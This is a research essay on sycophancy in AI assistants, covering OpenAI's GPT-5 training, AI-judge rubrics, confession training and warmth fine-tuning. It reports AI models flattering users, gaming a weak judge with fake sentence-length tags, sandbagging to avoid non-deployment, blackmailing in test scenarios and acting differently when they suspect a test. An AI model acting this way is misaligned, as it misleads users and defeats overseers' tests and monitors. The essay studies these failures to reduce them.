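OpenAI scored GPT-5's responses for sycophancy directly when it trained the model, and measured a large drop. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, some users complained that it was cold. By October, OpenAI was trying to win more daily users.

### How OpenAI scored the responses

After the April 2025 rollback, OpenAI relied partly on a new system prompt to make GPT-4o less sycophantic. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the new model, explains that system prompts are easy to change but affect responses less than further training does. OpenAI therefore had GPT-5 respond to conversations representative of those on ChatGPT, scored the responses for sycophancy, and used the scores as a reward signal in training.

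The sycophancy score depends on what the model wrote, whereas a thumbs-up shows that the user liked it. Suppose someone asks whether to put their savings into a friend's restaurant, and the model calls the idea brilliant without asking about the restaurant's accounts. The response should get a bad sycophancy score whether or not the user presses thumbs-up. A company can also score every response in a sample, whereas users react to very few.

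Scoring sycophancy separately from user approval still requires a judgment about whether praise was deserved. OpenAI doesn't say whether people or an AI judge assigned the scores, what criteria they followed or how often they were wrong. It gives more detail in the same system card about its measure of factual errors, for which an AI judge looked for errors and agreed with human checkers 75 per cent of the time. Judging sycophancy is probably harder, at least on personal questions, where nobody can look up the answer.

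OpenAI tested the trained models offline on a fixed set of messages that resembled real ones and could provoke a bad response. The most recent version of GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. The fast version of GPT-5, which answers most questions, scored 0.052, and the slower reasoning version scored 0.040. In early A/B tests, OpenAI checked a random sample of the fast version's responses to real users. Compared with GPT-4o, sycophancy was 69 per cent less common among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users.

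These are big improvements, but they don't show how much sycophancy remained. A fall of 69 per cent could take the share of sycophantic responses from 10 per cent to about 3, or from 1 per cent to about 0.3. The offline scores don't help, because OpenAI chose difficult messages for the test and didn't explain the scale. A random sample of responses reveals little about small groups of users, such as the 2 per cent who were gameable in the simulation by Williams and colleagues.

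The live trial had the same basic design as the one that led OpenAI to release the sycophantic update in April, but this time OpenAI measured the model's behaviour. A company can therefore use A/B testing and still control sycophancy, as long as it doesn't pick the winner by user approval alone.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the new reward. GPT-5 was a new model, OpenAI said it had also changed how it used feedback, and it published no comparison with a GPT-5 trained without the sycophancy score. User approval also still had some influence through the router, which selects the version of GPT-5 that answers each question. OpenAI continuously trains the router on several signals, including which responses users prefer and when they switch models. If people preferred the more agreeable version, this training could make the router send them to it more often. This probably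 made little difference, though, because the two main versions had similar offline scores (0.052 and 0.040).

### Using one kind of score to train and to test

OpenAI does not describe a separate scoring method for its tests. If it used the same method as in training, the results could overstate the improvement, because the model may have learned to avoid only the kinds of sycophancy that the method detects.

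Suppose a scorer catches 80 per cent of openly sycophantic responses but only 20 per cent of subtle ones, such as replies that omit the main objection to the user's plan. The table uses invented numbers.

| Per 100 responses | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Openly sycophantic | 12 | 2 |
| Subtly sycophantic | 6 | 12 |
| All sycophantic | 18 | 14 |
| Caught by the scorer | 10.8 | 4 |

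The measured rate falls by 63 per cent, about as much as GPT-5's offline score did, but the true rate falls by only 22 per cent. Users might be worse off, because they too find subtle flattery harder to notice.

OpenAI's live test rules out the simpler problem that the model had learned to behave well only on the offline messages, but not the problem above if the same method scored the live responses. A low sycophancy score also doesn't show that the model avoids over-correction, and OpenAI gives no figure for how often GPT-5 wrongly disagreed with users.

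Two outside evaluations that don't depend on OpenAI's own sycophancy score are encouraging, though they concern mental health more than sycophancy. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in October 2025 and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, but unable to pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. A lab at MIT found that GPT-5 handled simulated crises much better, but still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

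A company can reduce the problem by keeping some of its tests out of training. OpenAI has since done this for other behaviours. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI waited until training had finished to build some of its tests of whether the model respects restrictions. Half of its fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into breaking its rules, came from an attacker model that had supplied no training data. For sycophancy, a new judge would help more than new prompts, because if the old judge doesn't notice when the model omits an objection, it will miss this in new conversations too.

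### Complaints that GPT-5 was colder

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's list of models. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users said the new model was colder and that they felt as if they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI gave paying users access to GPT-4o again.

The complaints show that OpenAI lost some user approval with GPT-5, but not how much. OpenAI could have compared users' ratings in the same A/B tests it used to measure sycophancy, but the system card contains no such figures. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the average user liked GPT-5 less or a minority disliked it intensely.

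Users who found GPT-5 cold may have missed GPT-4o's validation, which would fit the low ratings for the accuracy-first assistant in Naveed and Fain's experiment. They may also have been reacting to its tone, since an assistant can contradict someone kindly or agree with them curtly. GPT-5 may have differed from GPT-4o in both tone and how often it agreed with users.

Attachment to GPT-4o could have caused the same complaints even if GPT-5 had been just as agreeable. People who talked to GPT-4o every day had grown used to its manner, and OpenAI removed it without asking them. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people, enough to produce many complaints while hardly changing an average rating.

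Usage limits may explain some of the general disappointment. Once a user reached the limit, a smaller and sometimes much weaker "mini" model took over. On short factual questions without web access, GPT-5's reasoning version answered 55 per cent correctly and its mini counterpart 22 per cent. Someone switched to a mini model halfway through a task might well conclude that GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4o, though they would be more likely to complain that it was careless than that it was cold.

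There is less evidence that GPT-5 had lost abilities. By OpenAI's measurements, the fast version produced 44 per cent fewer responses with a major factual error than GPT-4o. But factual tests are a poor measure of whether a model is a lively co-writer or good company, so people who used GPT-4o for those purposes may have lost something OpenAI wasn't measuring.

Tone and attachment fit the reported complaints best, since people described coldness and a lost friend. The complaints don't show how much users also missed being agreed with. OpenAI could test this by offering former GPT-4o users two equally warm versions of GPT-5, one more willing to endorse their mistakes. If users were equally happy with both, the complaints would not be a reason to bring back sycophancy.

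Restoring GPT-4o satisfied some users but undid part of the reduction in sycophancy. If the restored model was the one OpenAI had used as its baseline, it scored nearly three times as high for sycophancy as GPT-5's fast version. The users who went back to it were probably those who most liked its manner, and may have included some of the people most at risk from it. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

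OpenAI also let users choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". This seems a better remedy than restoring an old model, provided the choice changes only the tone. Someone who picks "friendly" may not want false reassurance. OpenAI would need a sycophancy score for each personality to know whether such users were getting it, and GPT-5's system card doesn't include those scores.

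### Code Orange and return visits

In mid-October 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and signalled that ChatGPT could become friendlier again. The same month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

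This doesn't show that OpenAI decided to make ChatGPT more sycophantic, since it could have pursued the target with faster answers or new features. But Turley wrote that the safer model's lack of appeal was to blame, and staff had less than three months to raise the number. Making the model more agreeable would have been a tempting way to do it, because the sycophantic version had won on daily return in April.

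OpenAI argues that return visits are a sign of usefulness. In August 2025 it wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It added that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked, and that people it really helps will want to use it for more things and keep subscribing. This argument has some merit, since someone who gets a lab result explained in two minutes and comes back a week later with another question has probably been well served, and a measure of time spent would not show that.

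But someone can also depend on an assistant through many short visits. A person who asks every morning whether they were right about last night's argument, and always hears that they were, counts as a daily user without spending much time. The break reminders OpenAI introduced that August might shorten a long session, but they wouldn't affect this person.

Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She began to worry around 2020, when people were relying on Replika, an app for creating AI friends that ran on OpenAI's technology, during periods of poor mental health.

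Research by OpenAI and MIT gives some support to this objection. The researchers recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may simply use a chatbot more, so the result doesn't prove that heavy use caused the harm, but it does make heavy use a poor sign that someone is benefiting.

A company could keep a target for daily users and still limit sycophancy by refusing to release any version that is more sycophantic than the last, no matter how many users it brings back. By October 2025 OpenAI had a score it could have used for this, though the rule's effectiveness would depend on how accurately the score measured sycophancy.

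### What companies measured in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the models that became ChatGPT's defaults that August, has no section on sycophancy. The closest test it reports is for emotional reliance, in which simulated users hold extended conversations with the model and OpenAI counts the replies that comply with its policies. GPT-5.6 Sol, the larger of the two new models, complied in 96.1 per cent of its replies, compared with 98.9 per cent for the previous default. OpenAI considers these results comparable, and reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did better than Sol. But the test covers only part of the problem, because an assistant could encourage a user to rely on friends and still agree too readily that the user's partner is to blame.

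Sol also did significantly worse than its predecessor on a similar test about self-harm, with compliance falling from 96.7 to 90.1 per cent. OpenAI released it anyway after live trials showed no increase in undesirable responses, and promised to investigate the discrepancy. In April 2025, too, a live trial had gone well while other evidence raised concerns. This time, at least, the live evidence OpenAI cited was about the model's responses rather than whether users enjoyed them.

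OpenAI also uses user feedback in a way that doesn't reward approval or flattery. It collects conversations in which users reported a factual error, then tests whether a new model makes mistakes in them. On these and two other sets of difficult prompts, OpenAI found that Sol's rate of factual errors was roughly 60 per cent lower than its predecessor's. It also checked whether Astra repeated the specific error the user had flagged. This method is limited because people report only the errors they notice.

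In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but adds a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. The term suggests that Anthropic also watches for a model that discourages people too much, a problem that OpenAI's sycophancy score for GPT-5 would not have revealed.

Anthropic has also used an automatic classifier to measure sycophancy in real conversations where people sought personal guidance (quoted in Willison, 2026). The classifier assessed whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9 per cent of conversations overall, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. Sycophancy in GPT-5 could vary as much by topic without OpenAI's figures showing it. The classifier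 also has a weakness, because Claude should hold its position only when that position is right.

For Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic puts more emphasis on an automated audit that tests Claude in thousands of simulated scenarios. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the model achieved the best results so far. An overall result like this can improve even if one behaviour, such as sycophancy, gets worse.

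Models also increasingly recognise that such scenarios are tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this affect a substantive choice, in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. If a model flatters people less when it suspects a test, a simulated audit will underestimate sycophancy. Samples of real conversations, like those OpenAI used for GPT-5 and Anthropic used for personal guidance, are a useful check on this.

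Companies usually compare a new model with their own previous one, and over a longer period the trend may be less favourable. *AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more*, a Russian news report by Gubailovsky, describes a study by Stanford researchers of how the known weaknesses of language models had changed over the years. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, but three had grown worse, including the tendency to agree with users. This is compatible with OpenAI's results if GPT-4o was unusually sycophantic, because GPT-5 could then be much less sycophantic than GPT-4o and still agree with users more than the models of a few years earlier did.

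## Honesty rewarded separately, and grading by AI judges

When OpenAI trained GPT-5, it scored the model's answers for sycophancy. In December 2025, its researchers proposed rewarding honesty separately. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the model answers the user and then writes a report on how well it did, and training rewards the report only for being honest. A more common approach is to write down how an assistant should behave and have an AI judge grade its answers against that description. Both methods can work without user feedback, but researchers at Meta have shown that an AI judge can reward agreement too.

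### A report with its own reward

OpenAI calls the report a confession. It lists the objectives a good answer should have met, assesses whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties or judgement calls. A judge model then scores the confession. Barak, Wu and colleagues explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (2026) that the confession does not lower the answer's reward, even if it reveals that the model cheated. They compare this to a tip line where the model can turn itself in and keep the proceeds.

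If the model lost its earlier reward by confessing, training would teach it not to confess. Suppose a flattering answer has already earned 1 point, and the model can earn another if the judge accepts its confession as honest. Suppose also that the judge accepts an admission 90 per cent of the time and a denial 50 per cent.

| | Expected total if it admits flattery | Expected total if it denies it |
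|---|---|---|
| Rewards kept apart | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |
| Admission cancels the answer's reward | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |

Even if the judge is easy to fool, honesty earns more reward than lying as long as the judge accepts an honest confession more often than the best available lie. Barak and colleagues expect this to hold in most cases, because a model that cheated on purpose can show how it did so, and checking one admitted fault is easier than searching an answer for every possible fault.

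One test of the idea used a deliberately weak judge. The model had to write sentences of prescribed lengths, for instance alternating between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences regardless of their real length, and the judge became worse at spotting violations as training went on. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, but their accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent.

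Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer training run, using tests unlike the training tasks. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to confess that this had caused it to fail an objective, and less likely to report being unsure. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, because false confessions were already rare.

The results varied between tests. In one, the model read that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50 per cent, which gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. Training seemed to make the model's confessions on this test worse. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say it did so to stay under the limit.

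### Confessing to flattery

Barak and colleagues report no separate result for sycophancy, but confessions could help AI judges catch sycophancy by omission, which they tend to miss. If an assistant praises a plan to invest in a friend's restaurant and leaves out the main risk, a judge that reads only the answer has to identify that risk on its own. If the assistant names the risk in its confession, the judge only has to check that the answer left it out.

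The model must first recognise that it left out something it owed the user. In the writing task, the user stated the rule about sentence length. But someone who describes a business plan rarely says "tell me if this is foolish", so the model would have to add that objective to the list itself. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not confess to something nobody thought to ask about.

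They also found that models confess less reliably when a failure comes from confusion than when it is deliberate. This could seriously limit how well confessions work against sycophancy. The model that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated approval nearly always described its harmful advice as good for the user. A model that reasons this way could sincerely report that it had met every objective.

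Sycophancy also involves influence, since a model may praise a plan because the user plainly hopes for praise. Barak and colleagues tested whether monitors could detect when a hint or a bias had affected a model's answer. Monitors that read the model's confessions often did worse than monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, though confessions sometimes helped. The researchers don't find this surprising, because confessions are designed to report wrongdoing rather than influence. But a company needs to detect influence if it wants to know whether the user's hopes changed the answer.

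Barak and colleagues say that confessions report misbehaviour but do not prevent it. Even a perfect confession comes after the answer, so the user may still read that the restaurant is a brilliant idea, give the answer a thumbs-up and hand over the money.

A company could compare models by counting their confessions of sycophancy. But if it released the model with the fewest confessions, it might be choosing the one that leaves the most sycophancy unreported. Training a model's answers to avoid whatever it later confesses would have a similar effect, because confessions would again count against the model. To use the counts safely, the company would have to check a sample of answers independently to measure how often each model confesses when it has been sycophantic.

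A practical advantage of confession training is that the judge doesn't need a list of correct answers. OpenAI could therefore add confessions to all of a model's training tasks, including ordinary ones, so that the model doesn't learn to be honest only in situations that look like safety tests.

### Written principles in training

A company that wants to change the answer itself can start from a written standard such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Anthropic's constitution describes how Claude should behave and why. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to avoid sycophancy and to tell people things they may not want to hear.

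These documents affect an assistant's habits only if the company uses them in training. One of OpenAI's reward signals measures how well an answer fits the Model Spec. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's methods more fully. Anthropic trains Claude first on documents that discuss the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, then on example conversations that follow the constitution, and finally with reinforcement learning.

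The experiments behind these methods tested for much worse behaviour than flattery. In fictional scenarios, Claude could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted temptation, but misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the training examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent with nearly three times as much data.

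In the most efficient examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice, often about reaching a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant gave a thoughtful answer. This set matched the best earlier result with one twenty-eighth of the data. It is also closer to the problem of sycophancy, because the user wants something and the assistant has to decide whether to go along with it.

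Claude wrote a first version of each of these answers, then reviewed the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit that section. The trained model misbehaved in about 1 per cent of tests, compared with 19 per cent when the rewriting step was left out. So much of the constitution's effect came from having a model apply it carefully to particular answers.

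The outcome therefore depends on how well that model applies the principles. Kutasov and colleagues also tried selecting examples with the preference model from Anthropic's ordinary training. This worked even less well than having an AI judge check that the assistant had resisted temptation. The researchers believe the preference model was poor at recognising good behaviour in these situations.

### How far such training carries over

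A company can't write an example for every misconception or quarrel, so its training has to carry over to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues found that it can: training on a large set of documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefits of such training survived later reinforcement learning. By contrast, training on close copies of the test scenarios improved scores on that test but not on a broader automated audit. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which written standard their earlier training had described.

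OpenAI had less success. Its paper *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compares training on documents about well-behaved AIs with training on documents about badly behaved ones. The choice of documents made no substantial difference on realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour. Training on documents about badly behaved AIs did harm in situations like those in the documents, but the harm tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason.

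Anthropic's own researchers have also become more cautious. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results from Kutasov and colleagues seven months earlier, because they searched for methods that generalise well and found some, while Lindsey describes what often happens.

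Sycophancy is likely to be hard to remedy because it can be narrow. In the simulation by Williams and colleagues, the model flattered the users who rewarded it but did about as well as before on standard tests. A remedy could be just as narrow, teaching an assistant to correct people on facts such as the date of Napoleon's death while leaving it just as agreeable when they discuss their marriages.

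In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten kinds of failure, including sycophancy, using public benchmarks to measure success. The best methods carried over to a benchmark the agents had not used, to long simulated conversations and to larger models, and largely preserved general ability. These methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. However, the agents need a benchmark that captures the failure, and the standard tests may not capture sycophancy.

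Teaching a model good principles also can't make up for a bad reward. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks encouraged cheating, and say developers still need to make rewards consistent with the constitution. The same kind of conflict would arise if an assistant were trained on many texts about candour and then on thumbs-up ratings.

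### Judges told to value supportiveness

Replacing users with an AI judge might resolve that conflict, because the company can tell the judge what to value. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the Meta team that audited preference datasets, tested the effect of asking a judge to value something as benign as supportiveness.

The researchers began with 3,602 values drawn from a catalogue of real conversations between people and AI. A language model rated how likely each value was to make a judge favour sycophancy, then predicted which of two responses a judge who prized that value would choose. From the values most closely tied to sycophancy, they chose 20 that differed in meaning, including empathy, courtesy, mentorship and social harmony.

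Claude Opus wrote the grading instructions, or rubric, for each value. The request did not mention sycophancy, but several of the rubrics came close to calling for it. The supportiveness rubric favoured responses that "validate their views" and penalised those that "challenge the user's position". The social harmony rubric rewarded responses that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also had a second rubric that favoured its opposite, which for supportiveness was honest, critical assessment.

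The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, with each rubric. For every prompt, the model wrote eight responses, and a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored them from 1 to 5. The training method, GRPO, measures how far each response is above or below the others:

advantage = (reward − average of the eight rewards) / their standard deviation.

Because of the division, a judge's slight preference can have a large effect on training. If seven responses score 4 and a more validating one scores 5, that response's advantage is about 2.6, the same as if the other seven had scored 1. The prompts came from two of the datasets in the audit, but training did not use people's choices between responses.

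After 1,000 steps, each model answered 3,328 messages like those in the team's experiment with user profiles, in which invented people press doubtful claims.

| Rubric used in training | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Emphasised the value | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Favoured the opposite | 36.93% |

The first and last rows differ by 2.95 percentage points, of which about two points separate the value rubrics from the neutral one. The gap had the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. The average gap grew throughout training, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at the end, so it might have widened further in a longer run.

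The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked the values to find it. The rubric for one value, "user compliance", rewards responses that "never push back or express disagreement", so it is unsurprising that that model became more agreeable. When they repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values, emphasising self-expression or context-awareness raised inappropriate agreement, while emphasising realistic expectations or intellectual objectivity lowered it.

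These differences are consistent with the rubrics' wording. The rubric for context-awareness asks for content that suits "the user's evident worldview", while the one for realistic expectations penalises a failure to correct unrealistic assumptions. The experiment can't show how often companies write rubrics of the first kind by accident. It also used only one small model. A language model picked out the 20 values tied to sycophancy, and the researchers did not check whether people would have agreed with its choices.

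Still, no user or annotator rated anything during this training, and the models learned to agree more because the written criteria rewarded it. A company could replace thumbs-up ratings with an AI judge that rewards supportiveness and keep much the same incentive. The problem would at least be easier to fix, because someone can read the rubric and delete the sentence about avoiding corrections, which isn't possible with a bias spread over a million thumbs-up ratings.

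A rubric can also err in the other direction. Rubrics in the experiment described the opposite of courtesy as "blunt honesty", with corrections delivered "without softening language". The experiment could not show whether models trained on such rubrics had begun to argue with users who were right, because none of the test messages contained a valid claim.

### Are prohibitions safer than preferences?

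The judges may have failed because of the kind of instruction they received. In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, a position paper from Tsinghua University, Cheng (2026) argues that developers should focus on what people reject instead of what they prefer.

Whether one answer is better than another depends on the person, the purpose and many interacting qualities. For example, how much detail is helpful depends on how much the reader already knows. Cheng argues that no finite set of comparisons can capture all this, so a model learns simpler signs of quality, including agreement with the user. Errors are supposed to be easier to identify, because a grader can check whether a response contradicts a known fact without deciding what the ideal response would be. Each new prohibition rules out more bad responses without allowing any that were already excluded, so with enough prohibitions, almost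 any remaining response should be acceptable.

Cheng supports the argument with earlier experiments in which models trained only on penalties for wrong reasoning did as well on maths problems as models trained in the standard way. The weak-judge experiment also fits the argument, because a judge that could no longer tell whether an answer obeyed the rule could still confirm a specific violation that the model had pointed out.

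Meta's rubrics fit it less well, because nearly all of them contain prohibitions. The rubric for supportiveness forbids challenging the user, and its counterpart forbids false encouragement. Both prohibitions are equally easy to write down, but they push the model in opposite directions, so the effect depended on what each rubric prohibited.

The effect of negative feedback also depends on who gives it. If users reject unwelcome corrections, training a model on what they reject will produce sycophancy too. Cheng counts the training method KTO among the successes of negative feedback, but when Williams and colleagues used it with simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their model learned to encourage gamblers.

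A ban on sycophancy also lacks the stability that Cheng attributes to prohibitions. "Do not confirm that 18 − 12 = 5" is a clear rule, but whether a reply breaks the rule "do not agree too readily that the user's partner is manipulative" depends on what the partner has done. A company would need a second rule against over-correction. A reply that says only that relationships are complicated would break neither rule, but it would be useless to someone whose partner is manipulative.

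Cheng concedes that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to write as prohibitions. Cheng proposes using prohibitions for safety, facts and logic, and learning the rest from preferences. That would help with false factual claims, but personal advice would still depend mostly on preferences, where sycophancy is hardest to detect.

Two of Cheng's other claims look too strong. Cheng says that no amount of preference data can remove the pull towards agreement, but people in the Community Alignment dataset slightly preferred the less agreeable response to invalid moral claims. Cheng also says that Claude is less sycophantic because Anthropic's constitution consists mainly of prohibitions. But the 2023 study Cheng cites for Claude's lower sycophancy found sycophancy in all five assistants it tested, and Kutasov and colleagues got their best results by teaching Claude the reasons for good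 behaviour and a fuller picture of its character, not just what to avoid.

Meta's experiment suggests a direct test. Researchers could write each rubric twice, once using only rewards and once using only penalties, and train a model on each version. If prohibitions are better in themselves, the models trained on penalties should agree inappropriately less often. The test would also need many messages from users who are right, to detect over-correction.

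## Whether a warm tone can be kept without false agreement

A rubric that forbids softened corrections may produce an honest assistant that few people enjoy using. Companies would prefer one that corrects people kindly. In experiments so far, training a model only to sound warmer has often made it less accurate and more likely to accept false claims. Researchers have since trained small models to be both more empathetic and less sycophantic, but only AI judges have rated the results.

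### Training models to sound warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. They took 1,617 publicly shared ChatGPT conversations and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite all 3,667 responses in a warmer style without changing the meaning or facts. The models then learned to imitate the rewritten responses, and human raters confirmed that the models came across as warmer.

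The researchers tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, medical questions and conspiracy theories. They also added remarks to the questions, such as a wrong guess at the answer or a statement that the user felt sad. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
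| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper illustrates the last case with a user who feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees. The abstract reports that errors rose by 10 to 30 points, but on the unaltered questions the average error rate rose by no more than 9 points on any task.

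Much of this rise isn't sycophancy, because the warm models also made more mistakes when the user had expressed no opinion. In the analysis that found an 11-point gap for false beliefs, the gap was 6.8 points when the user expressed no belief or emotion. So roughly four of the 11 points come from the user's belief, and the rest would probably have appeared without it.

### What the controls rule out

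Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested the warm models on general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests. The warm models did about as well as the originals, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

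The most informative control used the same conversations, with the responses rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The researchers trained three of the larger models on these. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 lower than those of the original models. So neither training on these conversations nor changing the style of the responses is enough by itself to make a large model inaccurate.

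The researchers acknowledge, though, that the cold responses differed from the warm ones in more than warmth. Directness might improve accuracy by itself, which would hide some of the damage from fine-tuning. They also counted "validating language" as part of warmth, alongside empathy and informality. Training a model to validate people will probably cause some false agreement, so a model that was friendly without validating anyone might have done better.

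A warm system prompt without any training had smaller and less consistent effects. But when the user stated a false belief, the prompt still lowered accuracy by up to 14 points in one model and 12 in another.

### A control with no change of tone

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added the missing control. They trained three small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on about ten times as many conversations as the earlier study, from the same source. One version of each model learned from the original responses and another from warm rewrites. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two of the earlier study's tests.

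| | Before training | Original tone | Warm tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, misconceptions | 74 | 65 | 65 |
| Qwen, misconceptions | 82 | 73 | 76 |
| DeepSeek, misconceptions | 73 | 70 | 71 |
| Llama, trivia | 66 | 64 | 60 |
| Qwen, trivia | 54 | 49 | 45 |
| DeepSeek, trivia | 49 | 35 | 44 |

On average, accuracy fell by 7 points with the original tone and 6 with the warm one. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is a mismatch between the long chats in the training data and the short questions in the tests.

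This is a good explanation for small models. It fits the earlier study's smallest model, which lost general knowledge and had no cold-trained version for comparison. But it doesn't explain why larger models got worse after warm training and not after cold training. Settling this would require training those larger models on the original responses.

Shi and colleagues can conclude less about sycophancy, because all three models took the user's side in more than 93 per cent of cases before any fine-tuning. That left little room for the rate to rise.

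Warmth did seem to do harm in another of their experiments. They built a smaller training set that matched the tests, to reduce the effect of the mismatch, and had GPT-4o write every response warmly. Accuracy on misconceptions and trivia hardly changed. But on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, honesty fell from 50 to 27 per cent in Llama, from 31 to 22 in Qwen and from 68 to 55 in DeepSeek. The test has only 125 questions, so the smallest of these falls could be due to chance.

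The two studies also had different results for emotional users. When Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to questions, their models became slightly less sycophantic and more honest, though sometimes worse at medical reasoning. So the effect of a user's sadness may depend on the model and on how the user expresses it.

### Finding agreement and praise inside a model

These experiments show how warmth and agreement changed under particular kinds of training, but not whether a model could have one without the other. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* investigated that question by examining the models' internals.

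As a language model reads and writes, each of its layers represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. To find how a model represents praise, the researchers averaged these lists over responses that contained praise, then over responses that didn't, and subtracted the second average from the first. The difference is called a direction. For example, if the lists had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) with praise and (1, 1) without, the direction would be (2, 0), and praise would correspond only to the first number.

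The researchers found directions for three behaviours: agreeing with a user who is wrong, agreeing with a user who is right, and praising the user. They used simple sums and facts that the model could demonstrably get right, so that they would not mistake ignorance for sycophancy.

The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. In the early layers of the model Qwen3-30B, the cosine between the directions for agreement with a mistake and agreement with the truth was about 0.99. It fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in later layers. The direction for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both throughout. This suggests that the early layers represent agreement in general, and that only later layers represent the two kinds separately.

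Even if the directions are different, they might not affect the model's behaviours separately. The researchers tested this by steering, or adding a multiple of a direction to the model's activations as it answers. The table gives the average change across layers, in percentage points, for the steered behaviour and for whichever of the other two changed more.

| Behaviour steered | Qwen3-30B: that behaviour | Largest other change | Llama 8B: that behaviour | Largest other change |
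|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with false claims | 16.6 | 1.0 | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Agreement with true claims | 8.7 | 0.4 | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 | 38.8 | 7.9 |

This is strong evidence that the three behaviours can be changed separately. It also matters for over-correction, because a method that targets only false agreement could still let a model agree with users who are right. But such a method requires the model to identify who is right, which it can do for simple sums but not for most quarrels.

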